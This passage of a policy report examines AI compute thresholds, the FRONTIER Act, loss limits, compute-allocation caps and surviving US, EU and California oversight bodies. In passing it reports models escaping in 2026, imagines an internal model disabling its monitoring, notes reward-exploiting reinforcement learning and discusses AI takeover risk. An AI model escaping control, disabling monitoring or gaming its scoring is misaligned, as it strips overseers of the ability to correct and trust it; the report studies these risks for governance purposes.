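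Part of the objection still applies. The framework adjusts the $500 million figure for inflation, but successful AI companies grow much faster than prices do. A firm with $40 million in AI revenue that doubled its sales every year would pass $500 million in the fourth year. It might be a software company whose own model is far behind the frontier. The framework also has no rule for counting compute when a company adapts someone else's model. SB 53, whose definition Counsel Stack reproduces, adds any fine-tuning to the compute of the original run. If Congress copied that wording, a large software company that lightly adapted a free Chinese model could exceed the compute threshold. The annual review that Anthropic proposed could correct both problems, and so could a rule like the European one-third limit for adapted models.

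"Most of Silicon Valley" is therefore a great exaggeration, but a law with a 10^25 threshold would eventually cover some large companies that are not developing anything new or dangerous. Those companies could afford the paperwork, and the burden on the public would be the time examiners spent on them.

### The FRONTIER Act

Congress already had a bill with a higher compute threshold. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and four others. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model by California's figure of more than 10^26 operations, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and sorts developers into tiers by money.

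| | Anthropic's framework | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10^25 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Company size | Over $500 million a year from AI, or over $1 billion a year on AI research | No minimum for basic duties. "Large": revenue over $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development in three years. "Very large": over $5 billion and at least $10 billion |
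| Changing the numbers | An agency reviews them every year | An official may raise them, but not lower them |
| Loss of control as a reportable incident | Only if it causes death or injury | Always |

The Act would give officials much stronger powers than the draft bill would. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a company's development, release or internal use of a frontier model after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewal only on a new finding. The company could demand a hearing and go to court, but only after the order was issued.

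The very large developers would also have to retain a licensed outside verifier and give it access to unredacted records at any time. A verifier who judged that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary.

Those powers are good news for anyone worried about AGI-scale systems, but the threshold is a concern because the Secretary could use them only against models above 10^26. The official in charge would have to review the threshold at least every two years, taking into account "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Cheaper hardware is a reason to raise the threshold, but better algorithms are a reason to lower it, which the bill doesn't allow.

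The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from adding their own duties on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for frontier AI, which would probably block much of what California's officials proposed in November. States could then struggle to cover models that the federal threshold missed. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no action after the House sent the bill to two committees on the day of its introduction. Unless Congress passes the bill before new members take their seats in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

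### The disclosures of 4 December

Four days after Sacks put the leading models at about 10^27 operations, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26. He added that some of these smaller runs had advanced the frontier. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and the company's chief architect, posted at almost the same time that people tend to overestimate the compute behind Anthropic's models and that many had used far less than 10^26. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reported both statements.

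If Congress had set the threshold at 10^27 operations, the figure Sacks associated with the frontier, these models would have fallen below it by a factor of ten or more. They also fall below California's threshold. The word "most" suggests that Anthropic trained at least one model above 10^26, in which case the company is a frontier developer under SB 53 and still has to publish a safety framework. But its duties to report on individual models would not cover the smaller ones. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could not suspend a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations, however alarming its behaviour.

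A threshold of 10^25 would have covered more of these models, though perhaps not all. "Far less than 10^26" could mean 3 × 10^25 or 9 × 10^24, and Anthropic has not said which. The European Commission may know, since developers must report totals above 10^25 to it. If Anthropic complied, the Commission had the figures before the public learned their rough size.

Anthropic has not named the models either. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about the size of AI models on the forum LessWrong, guessed in a reply to backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, that several versions of Claude Opus fell below 10^26. He thought the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, were probably above it. If so, the 10^26 threshold still covers Anthropic's best models but misses some just below them. This is a much less serious failure than missing the best ones, but the missed models would still include some that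 were at the frontier when they came out.

It is also only partly clear how Anthropic counted. McCandlish confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Nobody outside the company knows whether it includes the compute used to generate synthetic training data, or to build a larger model that was then used to train a smaller one. Epoch AI notes that developers rely heavily on both methods. Nesov suspects that one Opus version was trained partly using Mythos.

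The number format used in training could also determine whether the same chips, running for the same time, put a developer over the legal threshold. Nesov had guessed that the Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations in 8-bit arithmetic, but now thinks Anthropic may have used 16-bit arithmetic on about half as many chips. Chips work about half as fast in 16-bit arithmetic, so a cluster that would have performed 1.6 × 10^26 operations in 8-bit arithmetic would perform about 8 × 10^25 in 16-bit arithmetic over the same period.

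The disclosure was, in backslashN's view, bad news for any international agreement that depends on watching large clusters. One such proposal, *Plan A* from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, would have companies publish their training methods, assuming that inspectors were watching every cluster big enough to exploit them. If frontier models need less than 10^26 operations, smaller clusters become dangerous sooner. A cluster of about 25,000 H100 chips, running at 40 per cent of top speed, could perform 10^26 operations in about 116 days. That cluster would be a quarter of the size that Biden's order would have required a company to report.

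Nesov replied that it depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities need. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations and the newest training methods are three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10^26 operations, and matching its successors would take more. This is reassuring only about developers who lack that much computing power today, and both of Nesov's starting numbers are guesses.

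### Limits on pretraining loss

Kaplan was replying to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. On 22 November Pachocki had published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, and of one unreleased model. Companies had kept loss, a model's average error in predicting text, secret because it shows how good their data and methods are. Pachocki proposed that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and that each promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models to an agreed standard.

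A loss limit has one clear advantage over a compute threshold. If a company finds a way to train an equally good model with a tenth of the compute, the model's loss stays the same. The company couldn't get under the limit by becoming more efficient, which is how Anthropic's models came to fall below 10^26 operations. Kaplan also values loss as a research tool because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

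Kaplan nevertheless sees three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary by oaoage, sets them out with his figures. One is that loss does not reflect what a model gains from reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on an index that combines many tests of ability. The gap among OpenAI's models was wider.

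| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicted text best of the four and came third in ability. A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let o3 through.

Companies could also shift the figure by changing how they set up the training or format the test. This matters more for a limit than for a published statistic, because a company near the limit would have a reason to make its model look worse. Each company also measures loss on its own program code, so a reader can compare how fast two companies' loss curves fall but cannot tell whose model is ahead. A common limit would need a common test text, which every company would have to keep out of its training data.

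Kaplan's last concern is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. A model rewarded for results may learn to exploit flaws in the scoring. Pachocki proposed combining loss with other measurements, which would reduce the push towards reinforcement learning if those measurements captured what it adds.

None of this depends on laws that require companies to count operations, because companies were already measuring loss for their own purposes long before any government set a threshold. The count could still help in checking a reported loss, since a poor loss after an enormous training run would be suspicious.

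### Tests of ability and AI's share of research

Kaplan would track general ability together with the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He offered to share data on all three with OpenAI and others.

General ability is getting harder to test. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on METR's harder new tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate it would reach about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, in a year. Testers who wanted to compare models with people on such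 tasks would have to pay skilled staff for almost two months of work on each one, and developers might well release a stronger model before the work was finished.

The share of research done by AI bears more directly on the fear that AI will build its own successors. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three figures for companies to publish: how much of the research AI does, how well staff oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so someone else needs to check it.

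METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Anthropic let the evaluators state their main conclusions freely but removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers move faster. METR added that much of the removed material had several plausible interpretations and that its own staff and Anthropic's were both very uncertain how to read it.

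Anthropic had a good reason for the redactions, but that reason also supports giving the evidence to a government. A regulator with powers and secrecy rules like those of the Defense Production Act could ask for all of METR's evidence without passing it to rivals. But the regulator would also have to ask who, or what, designed the training run, because the number of operations used to train a model doesn't show that.

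### Caps on compute for capability research

More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter in late July asking the United States to support tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter did not specify the tools. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) lists some, compiled in a week for the AI Futures Project. The simplest is a temporary pause. Another is to require a company to spend at least, say, 70 per cent of its compute on serving customers and 25 per cent on safety research, leaving at most 5 per cent for everything else. The company would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share, so that auditors would not have to judge what counts as safety.

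They also suggest letting companies use only older models for AI research, perhaps ones that finished training at least nine months earlier. At METR's current doubling time, a model nine months behind would have a time horizon of about five hours when the newest model's was 27 hours. To enforce this rule, officials would need to know when each model finished training and which models the research staff used, and they could not learn either from a count of operations.

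Lifland and colleagues' preferred option is a cap on risk itself, enforced by outside assessors. As an illustration, they suggest limiting each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe to 1 per cent a month. That would allow a risk of more than 11 per cent over a year, which is startlingly high for a law to permit, and nobody can yet estimate such risks to within a percentage point. They concede that this option would take the most preparation and would be the easiest for an incompetent or malicious government to abuse.

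*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, November 2026) describes the allocation idea in more detail. Each company would record the chip-hours, chip type and user for every job on its chips. It would convert the hours to a common unit, such as H100-hours, and sort the jobs by purpose. It would then publish the share of compute used for each purpose, and an independent auditor would check the figures.

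Larsen and Dean's example company uses 64 per cent of its compute for capability research (experiments, data, and training stronger models), 19 per cent to serve customers, and 4 per cent for other research, including safety. They would cap capability research at 15 per cent. If companies began in January 2027, they estimate, this would delay an intelligence explosion (very rapid progress driven by AI that does AI research) by about a year. They say this would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they would use the year to negotiate something more durable. They say they are not very confident in any particular detail.

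The hardest step is deciding which jobs count as capability research. Research on making a model follow instructions can make it both safer and more useful, and Larsen and Dean would count any job that benefits capabilities as capability research. That rule is strict enough to prevent most cheating, but it could discourage safety work that also makes models better. A cap set as a share of a company's compute also allows more compute for capabilities as the company buys chips. If the example company grew its computing 4.4-fold, 15 per cent of the new total would equal all the compute it devotes to capabilities today.

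Of these measures, the allocation cap relies most on the compute counting that governments first required when they defended thresholds mainly by the risk of misuse. A training run of 10^26 operations on H100s at 40 per cent of top speed takes about 69 million chip-hours. A developer that calculates its total for the European Commission from the number of chips and their running time must already have reliable records of the chip-hours used in each large run.

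Those records cover only part of what an allocation cap would need, because the European count leaves out failed experiments, the testing of finished models and the compute used to serve customers. The cluster reports required by Biden's order would have supplied the total, but that requirement ended with the order. Without the total, an auditor could not tell whether a company had hidden some of its chips.

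Companies' compute estimates would also have to be more precise. The Commission accepts an error of 30 per cent, which does little harm when the estimate only determines who has to fill in a form. With the same tolerance, a company that reported using 15 per cent of its compute for capability research could be using 19.5 per cent.

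## What the thresholds left for governing AGI-scale systems

To audit a company's compute or limit how much of its research is done by AI, officials would need legal powers, reliable information and technical skill. Some hoped that rules defended by the risk of misuse would build all three in advance. That hope depended on the new institutions lasting, on their powers and skills working for AGI-scale systems, and on talk of misuse encouraging a race less than talk of AGI would.

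### What remained by December 2026

| Body | Legal powers | Information it receives | Staff and money |
|---|---|---|---|
| US testing centre in the Commerce Department, once the AI Safety Institute | None over companies | Access to models that companies agree to share | $10 million a year, no permanent director |
| Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security | Export controls on chips and, on a disputed reading of the law, on access to models | No regular reports on training | Its existing export-control staff |
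| EU AI Office | Can demand information, test models, fine companies and withdraw models from sale | Notice of models above 10^25 operations, reports of serious incidents | More than 140 staff planned in 2024 for all its work |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | None to stop a model. The Attorney General can seek fines | Incident reports, confidential summaries of risks from internal use | Has begun to hire specialists |

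The American testing centre has outlasted the 10^26 reporting rule. NIST set it up in November 2023 after Biden's executive order and gathered more than 200 partners among universities, companies and allied governments, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The Bureau of Industry and Security was responsible for the reporting rule, so the centre could continue when Trump revoked the order. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, removed "safety" from its name and complained of regulation "under the guise of national security". FedScoop judged that its main job, testing models and dealing with the industry, stayed more or less the same.

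The centre survived, but Congress gave it only up to $10 million for 2026, which on Clark's 2024 estimate would pay for the computing in a single training run of 10^25 operations. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee voted unanimously in June to put the centre into law at $20 million a year. Representative Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, called that sum insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet say how much the centre needed. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the cap on how many technical experts it could hire.

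The centre has also lost some of its independence. Its director lasted only days in April 2026. His successor, Chris Fall, left after about three months, and the head of NIST took over temporarily, The National CIO Review's *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment* reports. In June, officials told the centre to stop publishing its reviews of AI models while the administration carried out a new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. By November it still had no permanent director and was not publishing. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, adds that, according to two former officials, staff had recently been told to report informally to a White House office. Some people hope that closeness to the president will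 bring the centre more money. Critics fear that the White House will soften findings to please the industry, which outsiders could not detect because the reports are secret.

The Bureau of Industry and Security kept only the answers to its 2024 survey from the compute thresholds, and those answers describe the plans of companies that have since replaced their models several times. Legislators in the EU and California wrote the thresholds into statutes, and the reporting duties there are still in force. All three jurisdictions defended their rules at least partly by the risk of misuse, but only the rules passed as laws survived, which is the clearest lesson about what makes such institutions last.

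The European information could also help the US federal government, which has no general right to such reports itself. The AI Act lets European regulators share what they learn about incidents with their American counterparts, as the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* points out. The Institute also warns that incidents will go unreported unless officials read the Act with its purpose in mind. Besides the break-in at Hugging Face, it cites two other incidents from 2026: one at RubyGems, which distributes software packages, and a breach of an Australian government health portal.

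### What would have come anyway

Some of this capacity would exist without compute thresholds. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that by June 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to let the American centre test their models for national security risks before release. The agreements were voluntary and did not depend on the 10^26 rule, which was no longer in force by then. Britain's AI Security Institute has about eight times the American centre's budget, and the British government built it without any law that set a compute threshold.

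Most large developers would probably have published safety frameworks without California's SB 53, since Senator Wiener's office presented it as a way to turn companies' voluntary commitments into law. But the law added penalties for breaking a published promise, protection for employees who report dangers, and the confidential summaries of risks from internal use, which companies had little reason to volunteer to a state.

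The threshold contributed most in Europe. Without the Act's stricter tier for models with systemic risk, the Commission would have had no right to demand that OpenAI and Anthropic explain their escaped models. Legislators could have defined that tier by another measure, such as spending or test scores, but in December 2023 few tests existed and they wanted a rule that worked before a model was finished.

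The escapes of summer 2026 would have alarmed officials everywhere, but their responses differed in ways that give a rough idea of how much the earlier laws helped. The Commission sent the companies formal questions. Newsom's officials had SB 53 to build on and wrote detailed proposals within two months. Trump had no such law to use, and in September he asked companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact. Two months later his administration had not said how it would monitor the pact, according to ABC News. Politics explains part of the difference, since Newsom and the Commission wanted stricter rules and Trump mostly did not. But even a president who wanted to act would have had to improvise, as events in June had already shown.

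### Federal oversight without a threshold

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that it said could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and gave access only to selected partners. Kevin Hassett, who directs the National Economic Council, suggested licensing AI models much as regulators approve new drugs. Technology companies and others in the White House objected. CSIS recounts that the administration dropped a planned signing ceremony on 21 May at the last minute, and that the final order cut the time officials would have with a model from 90 days to 30.

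Trump signed that order on 2 June. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets a threshold based on capability rather than training compute. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of hacking skill. Developers can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other partners. Trump added that nothing in this part of the order authorised mandatory licences or clearance before release.

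Ten days later his Commerce Secretary used a much stronger power. Lutnick wrote to Anthropic requiring a licence before any foreign national could use its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The requirement applied worldwide, including to Anthropic's own foreign staff in the United States. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

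According to Cybersecurity News (2026), Amazon executives and NSA reviewers had warned that users might bypass the models' safeguards. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, read Amazon's analysis and found no danger beyond those posed by other public models, including Chinese ones. Lutnick let a group of approved organisations use Mythos 5 on 26 June and withdrew the whole requirement on 30 June, 18 days after imposing it.

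OpenAI was treated similarly but less harshly. At the administration's request, it limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 government-approved customers. NBC Palm Springs' *White House Requests OpenAI Restrict Release of New GPT 5.6 Model* (2026) reports that Altman told his staff the government was approving access customer by customer, and that this was not the system he wanted in the long run. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes Representative Trahan's complaint: "No law. No process. No oversight."

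Lutnick's legal grounds were weak. To restrict every foreigner, he cited a rule about the military intelligence services of a few countries, including China and Russia, and a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls a worldwide requirement on those grounds unprecedented. Commerce had also told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. Members of Congress had proposed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests they thought Commerce lacked the power to regulate it.

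Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that Fable's users send questions and receive answers without ever seeing the weights or the source code. Commerce could reply that a rival with access can distil the model. But Commerce's own rules don't treat showing a compiled program to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

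According to the essay, Commerce had removed another option by abandoning the Diffusion Framework, which included a category for model weights. That category would have helped only a little, because Anthropic had not sent Fable's weights to its users.

If Fable and Mythos took more than 10^26 operations to train, as Nesov guesses, Biden's reporting rule would have required Anthropic to send Commerce its test results and describe its safeguards months before June. Officials might then have found the weakness themselves instead of hearing about it from Amazon. They would still have had no agreed way to judge whether the weakness was serious enough to take a model away from its users.

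### Achiam's complaint

The same month, Joshua Achiam, who had led OpenAI's work on mission alignment, put some of the blame for this on AI safety advocates. He argued that they had pursued bills based on FLOP thresholds when they should have been developing technical standards. Adrien Ecoffet, also known for his work at OpenAI, and Yo (Yonadav) Shavit, who in 2023 had proposed a way to verify limits on training, responded to part of his criticism. The exchange included a link to the 2024 article in which Transformer had defended compute thresholds as a filter for selecting companies, a role that leaves open what standard those companies should meet.

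Achiam was right that Commerce still needed a test of how easily users could defeat a model's safeguards, and a rule for how easy was too easy. A training-compute threshold provides neither. SB 53 lets each company choose its own safeguards. The 10^26 rule came with only one federal plan for testing guidance, an instruction to NIST in an order that Trump revoked. Advocates also had little time to spare. Moses cites an estimate that only about 15 people work full time on AI safety legislation in California, and those who spent 2024 defending a bill could not write tests as well.

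Achiam's account of the cause was weaker, because many of the people who wanted compute thresholds also wanted standards. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues, including Shavit, listed a process for setting standards first among the building blocks of regulation. In the month of Achiam's complaint, Obernolte and Trahan were circulating a 269-page draft that paired transparency rules like SB 53's with $100 million a year for the centre that would write the tests, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. The centre had a small budget and three heads in a few months, and its superiors had told it to stop publishing. None of this resulted from advocates' choice of compute as the measure. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), the administration finished its voluntary testing framework in August and had still not published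 it on 10 September. Outside researchers could therefore do little to improve it.

### What carries over to AGI-scale systems

Several of the surviving tools address only misuse. In October 2026 the data company Scale published DualChem, a set of tests made with the American centre to help agencies judge how risky a model is in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as the first such product of their partnership. DualChem may be very useful to an official worried about nerve agents, but it does not test whether a model obeys its developer. The lists of approved customers from June have the same limit, because Lutnick sorted people by nationality and a model that acts on its own has no nationality.

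Tests of hacking skill are more useful for governing AGI-scale systems. Officials could use the NSA's classified tests to identify which models would be hardest to contain, since an escape like the one in July takes much the same skill as a criminal's break-in. The June order also lets developers ask for a judgment on models still under development, so the government could learn that a model is good at hacking before its release. But developers decide whether to ask, and the test measures only ability. The European Code is still the only one of these arrangements that expects developers to check whether a model tends to deceive or resist correction.

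Governments know least about models that companies keep for their own use. California's confidential summaries are the best source on them, and its whistleblower protections may be nearly as valuable, because employees can see what an inspector cannot. If staff noticed an internal model disabling its monitoring and the company decided the incident was not reportable, an employee's report could be the only way for the state to find out. Neither measure lets officials do anything about the model. Lutnick's letter was the nearest thing to a federal stop order, but it applied only to access, so Anthropic's American staff could have kept using Fable and Mythos for research throughout the 18 days.

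None of the threshold laws requires a company to report how much of its research AI does, though companies have begun to publish such figures voluntarily. In one experiment, Anthropic compared Claude's choice of the next step with a researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude matched the researcher's judgment 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent by April 2026. An official worried about AI that builds its successors would want that number every month from every laboratory. *Trust but Verify*, the study of SB 53, treats the law as a way to gather evidence for later, stronger rules, but the law does not yet gather the evidence that matters most for this danger.

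The routines officials developed for testing models and handling incidents may carry over to AGI-scale systems more reliably than the tests themselves. By 2026 several governments had staff who had received an unreleased model from a company, tested it under secrecy rules and returned the results. California's emergency office had a form for reporting incidents and staff to read the reports. Officials could use these routines to check a model for deception as easily as for knowledge of chemistry. But the American centre's routines are fragile because they rest on agreements that either side can end.

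### Building upwards from domestic thresholds

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, makes the best case that compute rules could grow into something adequate for AGI-scale systems. Haydn Belfield, of the University of Cambridge, wrote the paper while Biden's order was in force, though he did not put it online until July 2025. He starts from what the order already required and shows how each duty could become stricter as models became more capable:

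1. Companies tell the government about large training runs. Later they must argue in a "safety case", as nuclear operators do, that the run will be acceptably safe, and eventually they need approval before it starts.
2. Companies describe how they protect their models. Later they must meet fixed levels of security. RAND had defined five such levels, and Belfield wrote that no company had reached the third, which should stop criminal gangs.
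3. Companies report large data centres. Later auditors receive anonymised records of how the chips are used, or send coded challenges to random chips. A chip that does not answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. Inspectors might eventually visit.
4. Companies share the results of their own tests. Later independent bodies do the testing, during training as well as after it, and regulators decide whether the company may release the model.

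Requiring approval before training would cover models that no customer ever uses, and loss of control might begin with one of those. Belfield says that governments' fears about cyber and biological weapons drove the existing rules, and his first steps would look reasonable to an official who had only those fears. He therefore gives a definite route from misuse rules to oversight of AGI-scale systems, while most versions of the argument that misuse rules prepare for such oversight leave the route vague.

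The next institution would be an International AI Agency. Like the International Atomic Energy Agency, it would write standards, inspect projects and help countries share the benefits. It would grow out of the network of national AI safety institutes, whose staff would first exchange test results and then agree on common methods. Belfield is encouraged by the nuclear agency's slow start. Its first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, but 178 of the 193 United Nations members now belong to it.

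A Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, would give countries a reason to join. Each advanced chip would have an identity number and be listed in a registry, and only countries whose rules the agency had certified could import such chips. The United States and its allies might also train the largest models in a joint project with private companies, at a few heavily guarded sites.

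Belfield says his proposals assume that capability will keep depending mainly on ever larger training runs. He expected a run of 2 × 10^29 operations to be possible by 2030 in a data centre drawing five gigawatts, a scale that would leave only five to ten companies to supervise. He wrote that his proposals would be "much less motivating" if better algorithms weakened the link between training compute and capability.

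Better algorithms weakened Belfield's scheme. He listed GPT-5 among the next generation of large training runs, but it probably took less compute than its predecessor. Most of the Claude models of 2026 fell below 10^26 operations, so under his scheme Anthropic could have trained them without asking for approval unless governments had lowered the threshold, which Belfield expected to rise. The scheme lost its political basis even sooner, when Trump revoked Biden's executive order about four months after the date on the paper. Belfield's first and fourth steps both ended in advance approval, and in June 2026 Trump signed an order that disclaimed any power to require it.

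The parts of the plan that track chips have fared better than the parts that track models. A company that trains smaller models still needs many chips to run experiments and the AI agents that increasingly do its research, and those chips still come from very few suppliers. Belfield counted one to three companies at many steps of the supply chain, compared with 6 to 59 for each of the nuclear goods that exporting countries control. Commerce's November 2026 rule on data centres that serve Chinese companies already measures chip capacity. But the rule works against his purpose in one respect, because he would offer chips to any country that accepted inspection, including China, while Commerce aims to keep them from Chinese developers even if they accept it.

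### Did the thresholds feed a race?

There is no good evidence that compute thresholds sped up or slowed the race to build more capable AI. Every leading American developer faced much the same rules at the same time, so there is no comparison group. Economists sometimes detect a threshold's effect by looking for bunching, such as unusually many people reporting incomes just below the level where a tax starts. A cluster of models just below 10^25 or 10^26 operations would suggest that companies had held back. But Epoch AI's estimates of training compute from test scores are wrong by a factor of about two on average, which is enough to hide such a cluster. Anthropic's models did fall below 10^26, and the company attributed this to more efficient training.

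There is almost as little evidence that thresholds intensified the race. The Diffusion Framework's reuse of the 10^26 figure proves little, since the chip restrictions on China came first. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes Trump's policy as a sharp turn from managing risks to winning a race with China, but nothing suggests that he would have been less eager to win without Biden's rules.

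Talk of misuse may not be the safer kind, because describing what an attacker could do with a model also advertises it, at least to anyone who has enemies. When Anthropic warned in April 2026 that Mythos could break into almost anything, federal agencies and companies around the world scrambled to get access to it, according to CSIS. Sacks accused Amodei of having told Washington that he had built a cyber weapon, and said he "got everyone really worried". The warning made officials both more cautious and more eager to have the model. When restrictions followed, Stamos told reporters that if the administration wanted to beat China, this was "about the dumbest thing they could possibly do".

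Advocates' silence about AGI did not keep the idea from people in power. Trump now calls AI "super intelligence" and has set up a Super Intelligence Force to secure American leadership in it. The testing centre that began as the AI Safety Institute is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. These developments fit the fear behind the attention hazard, that leaders who hear about superintelligence will want to own it. They don't show that franker advocates would have made matters worse, because company founders had been talking to governments about superintelligence since at least May 2023.

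Open talk of AGI has also led to calls for restraint. In June 2026, Transformer reports, Anthropic warned that AI might soon improve itself without human help, and called for the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development. The company employees' July letter on pacing made a similar appeal. Both appeals came from inside the companies that were racing and concerned the danger that a misuse rationale leaves out.
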